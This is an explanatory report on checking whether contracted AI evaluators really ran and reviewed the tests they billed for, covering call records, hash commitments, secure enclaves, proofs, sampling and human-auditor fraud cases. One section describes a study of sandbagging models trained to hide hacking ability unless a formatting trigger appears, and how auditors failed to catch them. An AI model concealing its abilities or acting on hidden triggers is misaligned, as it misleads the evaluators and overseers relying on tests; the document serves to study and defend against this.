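A developer that runs the model on its own servers can record the time of each call the evaluator makes, the account that made it, the model version, and the number of tokens in and out. The evaluator can't edit these records, so they are much stronger evidence than the evaluator's own logs.

For the comparison to work, the evaluator should use one account for the scored runs and another for trials and tuning. Ideally, it also attaches the run's identifier to every call. Suppose that an average run makes 60 calls and uses 1.5 million tokens. After the developer sets aside failed requests, the figures might look like this:

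| Source | Runs | Calls to the model | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number claimed in the report | 4,000 | 240,000 | 6.00 |
| Transcripts as delivered | 3,720 | 223,200 | 5.58 |
| Transcripts without copies | 3,540 | 212,400 | 5.31 |
| Developer's call records | 3,540 | 212,400 | 5.31 |

The last two rows agree, which confirms that the distinct runs took place and the copies did not. The developer can then look up each copy. The copies have start times on a Sunday when the developer's servers received no calls from the evaluator's account, so a restart after a crash can't explain them.

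Real figures would rarely match this neatly. Runs vary greatly in length, so a 5% gap in total tokens could come from a few unusually short runs. Matching individual runs is safer. The sequence of token counts over 60 calls is distinctive enough to identify a run, even if the developer has agreed not to keep the text.

An evaluator could still pad the call records with meaningless calls, but it would have little reason to do so in an automated test, because 460 fake runs of 1.5 million tokens each would use as many tokens as 460 real ones. The bigger risk is that the evaluator makes real calls but runs easy tasks in place of hard ones, or runs the model in a broken test environment. Call records also can't show whether the evaluator's staff read the transcripts they promised to read.

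The developer has its own reasons to misstate the records. If it dislikes a result, it could claim that runs are missing and refuse to pay. The evaluator can protect itself by keeping the raw replies from the developer's servers, especially if they contain identifiers the developer issued. By default, Inspect saves the raw requests and replies only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. A contract should require the evaluator to turn on full recording, which takes more storage.

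A government that has hired an evaluator to test a company's model has to get the records of calls to the model from the company. It can then compare them with the evaluator's own account. The two organisations have different interests, but both might gain from making the testing look thorough. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and they judge that the top two levels are not yet feasible. If the evaluator runs a downloadable model on rented machines, the government can ask for the cloud provider's bills instead. These show how many hours of computing the evaluator bought, but not what it did with them.

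### Which score is correct

Suppose that 2,000 of the 3,540 distinct runs succeeded. If the evaluator divides by the 4,000 runs in the contract, the score is 50%. If it divides by the 3,540 runs it performed, the score is 56.5%. The 6.5-point difference is more than three times the standard error of 1.9 points for one configuration.

The 50% figure counts every missing run as a failure, although the model never had a chance to attempt the task. In a test of hacking ability, this would make the model look less dangerous than it is.

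However, 56.5% is a fair estimate only if the missing runs resemble the others. The score for all 4,000 runs would have been 61.5% if all 460 missing runs had succeeded, and 50% if none had. If the evaluator skipped the hardest tasks, on which the model succeeds only 10% of the time, the expected score for all 4,000 runs would be about 51%, and dividing by only the runs performed would exaggerate the model's ability. The report should therefore give the number of missing runs, the tasks they belong to, and the range from 50% to 61.5%.

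Copies can also distort the score. If the evaluator included the 180 copies, it would report 58.6% if all of them were successes and 53.8% if all were failures.

Software settings can accidentally cause unfinished tests to be counted as failures. For example, Inspect has an option to score runs that end in an error, so a crashed test machine could be recorded as a failure by the model. Inspect's logs also show how many runs each marking program scored and how many it did not. A client can check those two numbers to see how many runs the evaluator divided by when calculating the results.

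### Fixing the evidence before anyone asks for it

Many of these checks happen after delivery, when a dishonest evaluator has had weeks to tidy up its files. Hash commitments remove that opportunity. They rely on a property of modern hash formulas: nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash, or to work back from a hash to an unpredictable file. An evaluator can therefore give the client a file's hash without giving it the file. For the example contract, the procedure could work as follows:

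1. Before the scored runs, the evaluator hashes the tasks, the harness and the marking program, and sends the hashes to the client. It adds a long random number to each file first. Otherwise, the client could guess the contents of a short file and confirm the guess by hashing it.
2. At the end of each day, the evaluator hashes that day's transcripts, labels each hash with its task and attempt number, and sends the list. The client records when it arrived.
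3. When the runs are over, the client chooses some transcripts at random and the evaluator hands them over with their random numbers.
4. The client hashes those files itself. If a result differs from the hash it received earlier, someone has changed the file.

If there are very many files, the evaluator can combine the hashes in pairs, combine the results in pairs, and continue until one hash remains, which is the only one the client needs to store. For 4,000 transcripts, this takes 12 rounds. The evaluator can then prove that a transcript was in the original set by supplying 12 other hashes, which total 384 bytes with the common SHA-256 formula.

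A commitment proves that a file existed by a certain date and has not changed since, but not that its contents are true. An evaluator could commit to an invented transcript, but it would have to invent it on the day, before it knew which transcripts the client would choose. In the example, the evaluator would have either sent too few hashes each evening, which the client would have noticed at once, or committed to 180 copies that the developer's records would later contradict.

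Commitments also help when the client should not see everything. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that evaluators have reason to keep some test questions private. An evaluator can commit to these questions without revealing them, then later open the files to a neutral expert.

### Running the test in secure hardware

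Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, or enclave. The enclave encrypts its memory so that even the owner of the machine should not be able to read or alter the program while it runs. The processor also holds a signing key that nobody can extract, and it uses this key to sign a statement of what the enclave has loaded, called an attestation.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes steps for a public agency that uses AI to assess grant applications, and a client could adapt them to AI testing. The agency first publishes the hashes of the approved model, marking rules, prompts and software. When the enclave starts, the processor hashes what it has loaded. It signs these hashes together with the time and a nonce, a fresh number that stops anyone from passing off an old attestation as new. An outside verifier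 compares the signed hashes with the published list.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a version for AI safety tests in which the developer and the evaluator don't have to trust each other. Each checks the enclave's attestation before sending it anything. The developer then sends its encrypted model, and the evaluator sends its encrypted test code and questions. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and releases only the overall score. It also signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and publishes that statement in a public log. Neither side sees the other's files, and neither can swap its own afterwards without changing a hash.

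Their prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), on an ordinary processor. To make the model fit, they needed to compress it by storing its parameters less precisely. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test in the enclave, compared with 58.9% for an uncompressed version on a graphics processor (GPU), the usual chip for AI models. The attestation would correctly certify a score that understated the original model's ability.

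The prototype also generated only 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give the cost as 21.7 times that of the GPU, but it appears, from their price table, that this figure applies to the ordinary processor without an enclave. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. If a tenth of the tokens in the example contract are the model's output, the 4,000 runs would produce 600 million output tokens, which would take one such enclave about ten years to generate.

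Newer GPUs have similar protections and should close much of the gap. Schnabl and colleagues expected an overhead as low as fivefold on such hardware. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured the attestation step at about 1.2 seconds on a machine with an Nvidia H200 GPU, which is negligible for a test that lasts days. The largest models are a harder problem because they need many GPUs at once. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), protected GPUs did not yet support work spread over several GPUs, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.

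An attestation is no more trustworthy than the hardware behind it. Everyone has to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly broken into enclaves, for instance by interrupting the processor at chosen moments or giving it false information about where data sits in memory. Running the same test on hardware from several manufacturers would make a score harder to forge, but a flaw in any one manufacturer's hardware could then leak the model or the questions.

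The client also needs to know what the signature covers. In the AI service described in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), it covers the system image, the permitted software and the commands that start it. The service checks the GPU before loading the model, and users rely on that check instead of examining the GPU's evidence themselves. An agent test like the one in the example contract would be harder to cover, because the model works on other machines while looking for security flaws. Unless those machines also produce attestations, an evaluator could tamper with them.

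A dishonest evaluator has easier options than attacking the chip. It could load a program that prints a fixed score whatever the model does, and the processor would correctly certify that this program ran, so someone has to read the code before the client approves its hash. The evaluator could also run a genuine test ten times and submit the best result. The protocol in *Attestable Audits* publishes one attestation when the enclave starts and another with the result, so a client could look for starts that have no result.

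None of this is yet a standard product. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the evaluation services of Amazon, OpenAI and Google and found that none cryptographically signs its results.

### Proving the result with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a calculation gave a particular result without revealing the secret data used in it, and it doesn't require special hardware. For an AI model, the secret data is usually the model's parameters. The developer publishes a hash of them and then proves that a model with that hash gave a particular output for a particular input.

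South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, used a type of proof that is short and quick to check. Their software translates the model into a long list of elementary mathematical constraints and creates one key for making proofs and another for checking them. The developer runs the test in the normal way, saves the inputs and outputs, then produces a proof for each output and bundles the proofs together. Anyone with the checking key can confirm that every answer came from the same model and recalculate the score. A further proof can certify the score without revealing the individual answers.

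The developer can produce the proofs after the test, so it can also wait until a client challenges the results. The client might pick some answers at random and demand proofs only for those, which would take much less computation than proving every answer. It can use sampling statistics to decide how many to pick.

The time needed to produce a proof rises steeply with the size of the model. A small image classifier with 19,800 parameters took 3.1 seconds per proof. A language model with 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes, and needed a proving key of 219 gigabytes. Checking the proof took under three seconds. The language model also needs a separate proof for each token it writes, so a 100-token answer would take more than three days on one machine, although several machines could share the work. South and colleagues accept that this makes the method impractical for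 the most advanced models for now.

Later methods are much faster:

- *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an existing system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for one proof on Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. Its own method commits to the whole calculation in about six milliseconds and then reveals only selected paths through the model. It is far cheaper, but a client who sees only some of the steps has a chance of catching a cheat and no proof that every step was correct.
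- *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately and links the layers with hashes, so that many machines can work in parallel. Each layer's proof takes up about 6.9 kilobytes, in tests on fairly small layers.
- *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reached 13 billion parameters, with 131 seconds of proving for a 512-token passage. It proves facts about how a developer trained a model, so the figure shows how fast the mathematics is improving but is not the cost of proving a test score.

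Even a fast proof of the model's output would cover only part of the example contract, because the model also has to run commands, change code and check whether the repaired software works. South and colleagues say it would be much harder to prove that code written by a model ran correctly, while keeping that code private, than to prove the model's output.

Only someone with the model's parameters, normally the developer, can make these zero-knowledge proofs. When the developer is also the client, it already knows from its servers what its model wrote, so it would learn nothing new about the evaluator from a proof. It would gain more from an attestation that the agreed harness and marking program had run. The proofs would be more useful to a government or the public, who would otherwise have to take the developer's word that the right model was tested.

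For a contract like the example, the best use of money at present would be matching each run with the developer's call records and collecting hashes every day. Both need only ordinary software, and together they would have exposed all 460 missing runs.

Neither those checks nor the most advanced proof can show that the test was good. South and colleagues warn that a certified result is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". If the marking program wrongly rejected correct repairs, it would do so in all 4,000 attested runs, and the client would receive valid proof of a misleading score. Trying the program on a known correct repair, as the contract requires, would catch that error without cryptography.

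## How much of the work has to be rechecked?

A program can match every run in the 4,000-run example contract with the developer's call records in minutes. Other checks take a person's time or more use of the model, such as reading a transcript to see whether the model cheated, marking a repair by hand, or running a task again. A client can rarely do these for every run, so it has to check a sample.

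### How many runs to check

If a share p of the runs are defective and the client picks n runs at random to recheck, each has a 1 − p chance of being sound. The chance that all n are sound is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding at least one defective run is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance, n has to be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p), which is close to 3 ÷ p when p is small.

| Share of runs that are defective | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one, in a very large set | The same, in a set of 4,000 runs |
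|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 58 |
| 1% | 299 | 288 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 2,108 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | Less than one defective run |

The size of the set has little effect on how many runs the client needs to check, unless defects are rare. If only one of 4,000 runs is bad, the client would have to check 3,800 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it.

Reading 299 transcripts would take about 50 hours, compared with almost 17 weeks for all 4,000. If a sample of 59 transcripts has no defects, the client can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the runs are defective, but that could still mean about 200 defective runs out of 4,000.

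The formula also assumes that the reader recognises every defect. If a reader notices only half of them, the client has to halve the defect rate in the formula. Finding a 1% defect rate would then take 598 checks instead of 299.

A much smaller sample may be enough to deter fraud. The example contract pays $50 for each run, so an evaluator that faked 40 runs would save at most $2,000. If the client checked 59 runs at random, it would have a 45% chance of picking at least one fake. If the client could then prove the fraud and recover the full $400,000, the evaluator's expected loss would be about $180,000. This threat would not prevent honest mistakes, so the client still needs the larger sample to find them.

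### Choosing at random, and choosing by risk

The client should choose which runs to recheck only after the evaluator has delivered the work or committed to it with hashes. An evaluator that knew the choice in advance could do those runs carefully and skimp on the others, and the client would then learn nothing about the others from the recheck. The evaluator can safely know how many runs the client will recheck, but not which ones.

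Neither side should control which runs are rechecked, because a client that wants to reject the work could pick runs it already knows are weak. Each side can commit to a secret number and reveal it after delivery. They can then use the sum of the two numbers to seed the random number generator that picks the runs.

The client should also pick individual runs, even though checking every run of a few tasks is more convenient. Suppose the 40 defective runs are all ten runs of four tasks with a broken marking program. If the client picks 300 runs individually, it has about a 96% chance of including at least one defective run, compared with 27% if it picks 30 whole tasks, which also makes 300 runs.

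Random sampling is a poor way to find rare but serious events. After the test-environment failures of 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs, far more than the formula would require for a common defect. A client that can't read every run should choose some by risk. If a model succeeded at a dangerous task in three of 4,000 runs, the client should read all three, because the conclusion depends on them. It should also look at runs the evaluator excluded, scores someone changed by hand, and runs that ended unusually early.

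Those runs can't show how common defects are overall, because the client picked them for looking suspicious. The client might therefore check 299 random runs and another 100 chosen by risk, and keep the two sets of results separate.

### When the model answers differently the second time

Auditors use "re-performance" to mean repeating a sample of someone's work to see whether the result holds. (In federal contracts, the same word means that the contractor redoes faulty work.) In an AI evaluation, the easiest way to do this is to mark the saved outputs again with the original marking program. Because the outputs haven't changed, an ordinary program should give the same marks, and any difference needs an explanation.

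In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) rechecked AI agents' results on 108 professional tasks. When they ran the test's own marking program on the saved output, some recorded passes scored zero. They also checked whether the answers came from traceable work, whether the agents had falsely claimed success, and whether results stayed in the same band (pass, partial or fail) over five runs. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes met all four checks. The other 65 weren't necessarily wrong, because a recorded pass was also rejected if the marking program couldn't be rerun offline.

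If the model is run again, however, even an honest evaluator will get a different score. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* with 60,000 runs, putting three models through 500 software-repair tasks ten times in each of several configurations. Within each configuration, the highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and these small differences grew into different approaches to the problem.

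Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores still varied with the model's temperature, which controls deliberate randomness, set to zero. Setting it to zero can also change what the test measures. One model solved 31.4% of tasks at its normal temperature and 20.4% at zero. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against adjusting the temperature just to reduce noise.

The client has to work out how large a difference chance can produce. For n independent runs with a success rate of s, the standard error of the score is the square root of s(1 − s)/n. For two independent batches, Miller gives the standard error of the difference as the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. With 400 runs in each batch and a score near 50%, the standard error is 2.5 points for each batch and 3.5 points for the difference. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.96 gives 6.9, so two honestly run batches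 will differ by up to about 7 points in 95% of cases.

That figure assumes that each run uses a different task. It changes if the evaluator repeats tasks, and it also depends on whether the client rechecks with the same tasks or new ones. With the success rates assumed earlier (50% on average, with a standard deviation of 35 points between tasks), the standard error of the difference for T tasks with k attempts at each is:

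- √[2 × (0.1225/T + 0.1275/(kT))] if the second batch uses new tasks of the same kind
- √[2 × 0.1275/(kT)] if it uses the same tasks, because their difficulty then affects both batches equally

| Each batch of 400 runs | 95% range with new tasks | 95% range with the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 400 tasks, one attempt each | ±6.9 points | ±4.9 points |
| 80 tasks, five attempts each | ±11.9 points | ±4.9 points |

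Repeating the evaluator's own tasks is the better way to check whether it reported its results accurately. Using new tasks also tests whether the evaluator chose representative ones.

For the example contract, the client could pick 100 tasks at random, run each once more in one configuration, and compare the results with the evaluator's five original attempts at the same tasks. The standard error of the difference would be 3.9 points, so if the results differed only by chance, the gap would be at most 7.7 points in 95% of cases. The check would probably detect a score inflated by 15 points, but not one inflated by three. At the contract's price, the 100 runs would cost $5,000.

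A changed result on a single task means very little. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the same coding agent five times on 32 test cases. The overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100, but 16 of the 32 cases passed in some runs and failed in others. A client that compared individual cases could have accused an honest evaluator of misreporting as many as half of them.

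Even a gap too large for chance can have an innocent cause. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists retry rules, time limits and the settings of the connection to the model as sources of variation. According to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), the configuration of the test machines can change scores by several points, sometimes more than the gap between the top models. The tasks can also change if they depend on outside software that has changed since the original test. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, list this as one way such tests accumulate defects. They found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in a widely used test, and fixing those defects raised agents' scores by up to 12 points.

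Reported margins of error may leave out some of this variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If that applied to the two batches of 400 runs, the true range would be about 12 to 17 points instead of 7. The client can measure the variation with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. The same paper uses this test. If two of the client's own batches differ by ten points, the client can't blame the evaluator for an eight-point gap between their results.

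The contract should set in advance how far a repeated result may differ from the original, and what happens if the difference is larger. Both sides could reasonably start by comparing versions and settings, then repeat the sample on the same machines. A mismatch is a reason to investigate, but proving misconduct takes other evidence, such as call records that contradict the transcripts.

### Measuring how much a checker misses

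The number of checks needed depends on how often the evaluator notices a defect, and the client can't learn that from the evaluator's files. The client can measure it with planted items, which are tasks whose correct answers it already knows or flaws it already knows about. For example, it might give the evaluator 200 transcripts to review, including ten it has planted in which the model cheats in a known way. The evaluator should know that the batch contains planted items, but not which ones they are.

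If the evaluator finds seven of the ten, its measured detection rate is 70%, but with so few items the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 35% to 93%. Finding 35 of 50 would narrow it to 55–82%, and finding 70 of 100 to 60–79%. Even finding all ten would be consistent with a true rate as low as 69%.

Planted items also allow a rough estimate of how much remains undiscovered. Suppose the evaluator finds seven of ten planted cases of cheating and 14 others that the client didn't know about. At a detection rate of 70%, the transcripts probably contain about 20 genuine cases (14 ÷ 0.7). Uncertainty in the detection rate alone widens the estimate to a range of 15 to 40. The estimate also assumes that the planted cases are as hard to spot as the real ones. If the client plants obvious cheating, it will overestimate the evaluator's skill.

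An evaluator could get a perfect detection rate by flagging every transcript, so the client should include some items it knows to be sound and count how many the evaluator wrongly flags. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) recommends reporting the detection rate and the false-positive rate together.

They also warn against relying on several AI reviewers that share blind spots. If the errors of n reviewers have a correlation of ρ, the group provides only as much information as n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent reviewers. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine AI judges, from seven model families, that was worth about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Adding more judges with that correlation could never make the panel worth more than 2.3 independent votes. A person, or an ordinary program that checks one specific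 fact, may add more than another AI model.

### Testing evaluators on models with hidden problems

Researchers have also planted problems in the models themselves. In these exercises, called auditing games, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and another tries to find it without knowing what was done. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, summarise an early game from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. A team with the model's parameters and training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only send it questions did not.

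Britain's AI Security Institute ran a harder game with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic. The game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), tested whether evaluators could detect sandbagging, in which a model conceals its true abilities during a test. The "red team" prepared five models and trained two of them to perform badly unless their instructions contained a secret trigger, so that the organisers could prove the ability was there. One model, Oak, did badly at hacking tasks when its list of tools was indented with the usual four spaces, but did well when it was indented with two.

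The other three models were benign, but the red team made them look suspicious. The "blue team" of three or four people did not know which models were benign. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different instructions and examine the models' internal activity. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models on up to 16 worked examples of a task. A model whose score jumped after training on one correct example might have been hiding the ability.

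| Model | What the red team had done | Blue team's estimated chance of sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Trained it to imitate a weaker model on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Trained it to do badly at hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, but trained it to overuse double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, but trained it to switch languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
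| Yew | Benign, a small model padded with layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it was confident that only Cedar should be deployed. Training exposed Cedar and helped clear Maple, but the team became less suspicious of Oak and still suspected two benign models.

These results are alarming for anyone who relies on a brief outside test, but they don't give a usable detection rate. The blue team caught one of the two sandbagging models in each phase, which gives a 95% interval for the detection rate of about 1% to 99%. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models (including five from a practice game) and one blue team are too few for such estimates. Real sandbagging might also be easier to detect, for example if a model wrote about its plan while reasoning.

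The game shows why clients need to include sound items as well as flawed ones when they test an evaluator. In the first phase, the blue team flagged four of the five models. Without the benign models, this would have looked like a partial success, because the team correctly flagged Oak. Access and time also mattered. Later analysis suggested that the team would probably have caught Oak and cleared Yew if it had had time to train them on the right tasks. A client that uses a similar test to choose an evaluator should allow the same hours and access as the real job, or the result may be a poor guide to how the evaluator will perform.

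### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on whether rechecking changes auditors' behaviour comes from outside AI. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state regulator. The factories chose their auditors and reported paying them an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) per audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

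Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose about half to remain in the old system and changed four things for the others:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
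- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the percentage, but the visits, called back-checks, were unannounced.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

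Towards the end of the trial, the colleges also back-checked plants in the old system, without using the results to reward or punish anyone. Duflo and colleagues could then compare the auditors' honesty in the two groups.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit. For particles in chimney smoke, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. The auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit, compared with 59% in the back-checks. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

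The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, but the auditors' smoke readings still clustered below the limit more than the back-check readings did. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the change.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, but the share of plants within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's habit of reserving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations.

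A second experiment suggests that more checking is not enough by itself. The regulator increased its own inspections of some plants from two to four a year. Inspectors cited more violations, but in the preliminary results those plants did not pollute significantly less (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, a report for the trial's funders).

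### What AI clients can take from the trial

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they couldn't measure how much each one contributed. The auditors' reported pollution levels jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay helped, but every auditor in the new system got it at the same time, so something else might have changed too. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the back-checks. Without back-checks, a well-paid auditor could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. An AI client that adopts only back-checks therefore has no good reason to expect an 80% fall in false reports.

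It also matters who does the back-checking. A developer that hires an evaluator to test its own model is in the position of the factory, and could recheck only the results it dislikes. For the arrangement to resemble Gujarat's, someone else would have to choose the sample, pay for the repeat tests and receive the results. A government that buys tests of other companies' models could fill that role more naturally, if the developers give the back-checker access.

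AI evaluations are harder to repeat than pollution readings. The engineering colleges used the same standard procedures as the auditors, at the same places in each plant. Someone back-checking an AI evaluation would need the same model version, harness and settings, so the developer would have to keep them available for several weeks after the original test. If an embedded evaluator observed a training run that has since ended, a back-checker could only read the records, interview the same people and judge whether the conclusions were reasonable.

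Random assignment would be difficult because AI evaluators are few and specialised. Freedman estimated that there were a few dozen worldwide, not far from the 42 audit firms working in Gujarat in the trial's first year. Gujarat's auditors all took the same kinds of readings, but an organisation that tests models' knowledge of biology may be unable to test their hacking ability, so a random draw among qualified evaluators might include only two or three. Evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for work that takes similar effort to start.

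Central payment looks easier to copy, since developers could pay into a fund that somebody else controls. The trial's fee also covered the cost of doing the work properly. For AI evaluators, that would have to include enough computing power and time with the model, because even independent evaluators need both to run their tests.

Accuracy pay would be the riskiest part to copy. In Gujarat, a back-check gave a reasonable measure of the truth. An AI client could pay for accuracy on planted items or on marks that independent experts have confirmed, as long as it penalised false alarms as well as missed problems. But if it paid evaluators for matching a second evaluator's opinion of whether a model is deceptive, both might learn to give the safe, conventional answer. Duflo and colleagues measured Gujarat's system for only two years, and they caution about a related weakness, that back-checkers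 might eventually collude with the auditors they check.

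## How have missing and deficient work been discovered in practice?

There appears to be no public record of an AI evaluator billing for tests it did not run. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because the field is small, embedded evaluation is only weeks old, and contracts, transcripts and payment disputes are nearly always private. A developer that discovered missing runs might prefer a private refund to announcing that part of its model's safety testing never took place.

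Even an alleged fraud against a government can stay out of public view for years. In July 2011 a former manager sued USIS, a company that carried out background checks for the US government, alleging that it had skipped work since 2008. According to the House Oversight Committee Democratic staff's *Contracting Out Security Clearance Investigations* (2014), a federal court kept the lawsuit sealed until 30 October 2013.

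The best-documented cases therefore come from other kinds of contracted testing and review.

### Background checks that nobody reviewed

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) paid a contractor, USIS, between $95 and $2,500 for each background investigation of a person seeking a federal job or security clearance. USIS investigators interviewed applicants and people who knew them, searched records and wrote reports. The contract required a USIS reviewer to check every report before the company submitted the case for payment.

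When USIS marked the last report in a case "Review Complete", OPM's computer system released the case and OPM paid most of the fee, so payment depended on a label that USIS applied itself.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Complaint* (2014) alleged that USIS had released at least 665,000 investigations, about 40% of its total, between March 2008 and September 2012 without reviewing every report in them. Employees called the practice "dumping" or "flushing". They counted the reports that reviewers had not reached by the end of the day and used a program called Blue Zone to mark them all as reviewed at once. They started with the reports they considered least risky and dumped more at the end of each month, quarter and year to meet revenue targets.

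In most of these cases, the investigation took place but the review did not, although the former manager's lawsuit also alleged that some cases were never investigated. The equivalent in an AI evaluation would be to complete every run but not read the transcripts as promised.

OPM first noticed the problem in its own data. In April 2011 it examined one week of records from February and found that four USIS employees had released 13,113 reports, or about 3,278 each. In a 40-hour week, that would leave 44 seconds per report. The system's records also showed that USIS staff had never opened many of the reports.

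USIS replied that it reviewed every report, and it blamed software problems. The Justice Department alleged that this was false and that the dumping continued until at least September 2012, about 17 months after OPM's letter.

The complaint describes several ways in which USIS avoided detection:

- It stopped dumping while OPM's auditors were on site in September 2011. An internal email put the backlog awaiting review and release at almost $8 million, a record, and the chief financial officer expected most of it to "flush" in October.
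- It held a second contract to carry out final checks and close cases for OPM, including cases it had investigated itself. Staff used what they learned from that work to predict which types of case federal reviewers would examine, and avoided dumping those.
- OPM returned an unusual number of faulty cases that one employee had released. Managers told staff not to log those cases as deficient, in case OPM audited the logs.

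An OPM official told congressional investigators that USIS "knew how we were auditing", knowledge that would have been less useful against a random sample.

OPM had also been rewarding USIS for speed. Democratic staff of the House Oversight Committee found that in October 2008 USIS reported cutting the number of cases that were 180 days old from 21,000 to 50 in one quarter. OPM paid it about $11.7 million in performance bonuses for 2008 to 2010. An improvement that large might have been real, but OPM should have had an explanation for it before paying a bonus.

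Blake Percival, the manager who sued, had overseen 350 employees. He said USIS fired him in June 2011 because he refused to dump cases. He sued under a law that lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and share any money recovered, and the Justice Department later joined his case. USIS and its parent company filed for bankruptcy in February 2015, then settled by giving up their claim to at least $30 million in payments from OPM. The Justice Department noted that the claims against them were only allegations, with no finding of liability.

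Establishing how much damage the missing reviews had done was harder. Federal News Network reported that OPM's investigators rechecked 1,100 of 103,369 cases. If they chose those cases at random, they had a 95% chance of including at least one seriously flawed case even if only about one in 370 was flawed. But gaps in the contractor's records can limit a recheck done years later. The inspector general for the Internal Revenue Service sampled 76 employees who had been investigated in that period and found inadequate documentation for all but one. As FEDweek noted, policies at the time did not require anyone to keep those documents, so their absence could not show that the work was never done.

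### Why fast reviews are not always fake

The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Investigative Services' Case Review Process over Background Investigations* (2014) examined cases closed between October 2012 and August 2013 and found more suspicious timing. One USIS reviewer had completed 15,152 reviews in a month, mostly within minutes of one another. Over 160 working hours, that would be one every 38 seconds. A second USIS reviewer also had an abnormal number, and OPM's own monitoring had caught only one of the two.

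The auditors accepted that a reviewer could legitimately sign off cases in bulk, for example after reading them earlier, but they found these rates too high. OPM's system also automatically marked a report "Review Complete" after 30 days of waiting, so the label did not always mean that a person had claimed to have read it.

The auditors then sampled 328 cases from USIS and two other contractors, and found 17 reports that nobody had reviewed. The system had released 15 of them automatically. Ten came from KeyPoint, one of the other contractors, which said its reviewers did not expect to see certain criminal-record checks and let the system release them. This still breached the contract, but it looks more like a misunderstanding than a scheme.

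OPM could also make the opposite error and count an unreviewed report as reviewed. It treated opening, editing or printing a report as a sign of review, but an employee might open a report just to look something up. An AI client that logs which transcripts an evaluator opens would have the same problem. The log could show which transcripts nobody opened, but planting a few known problems in the others would better test whether someone had read them.

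### Laboratory results that were too alike

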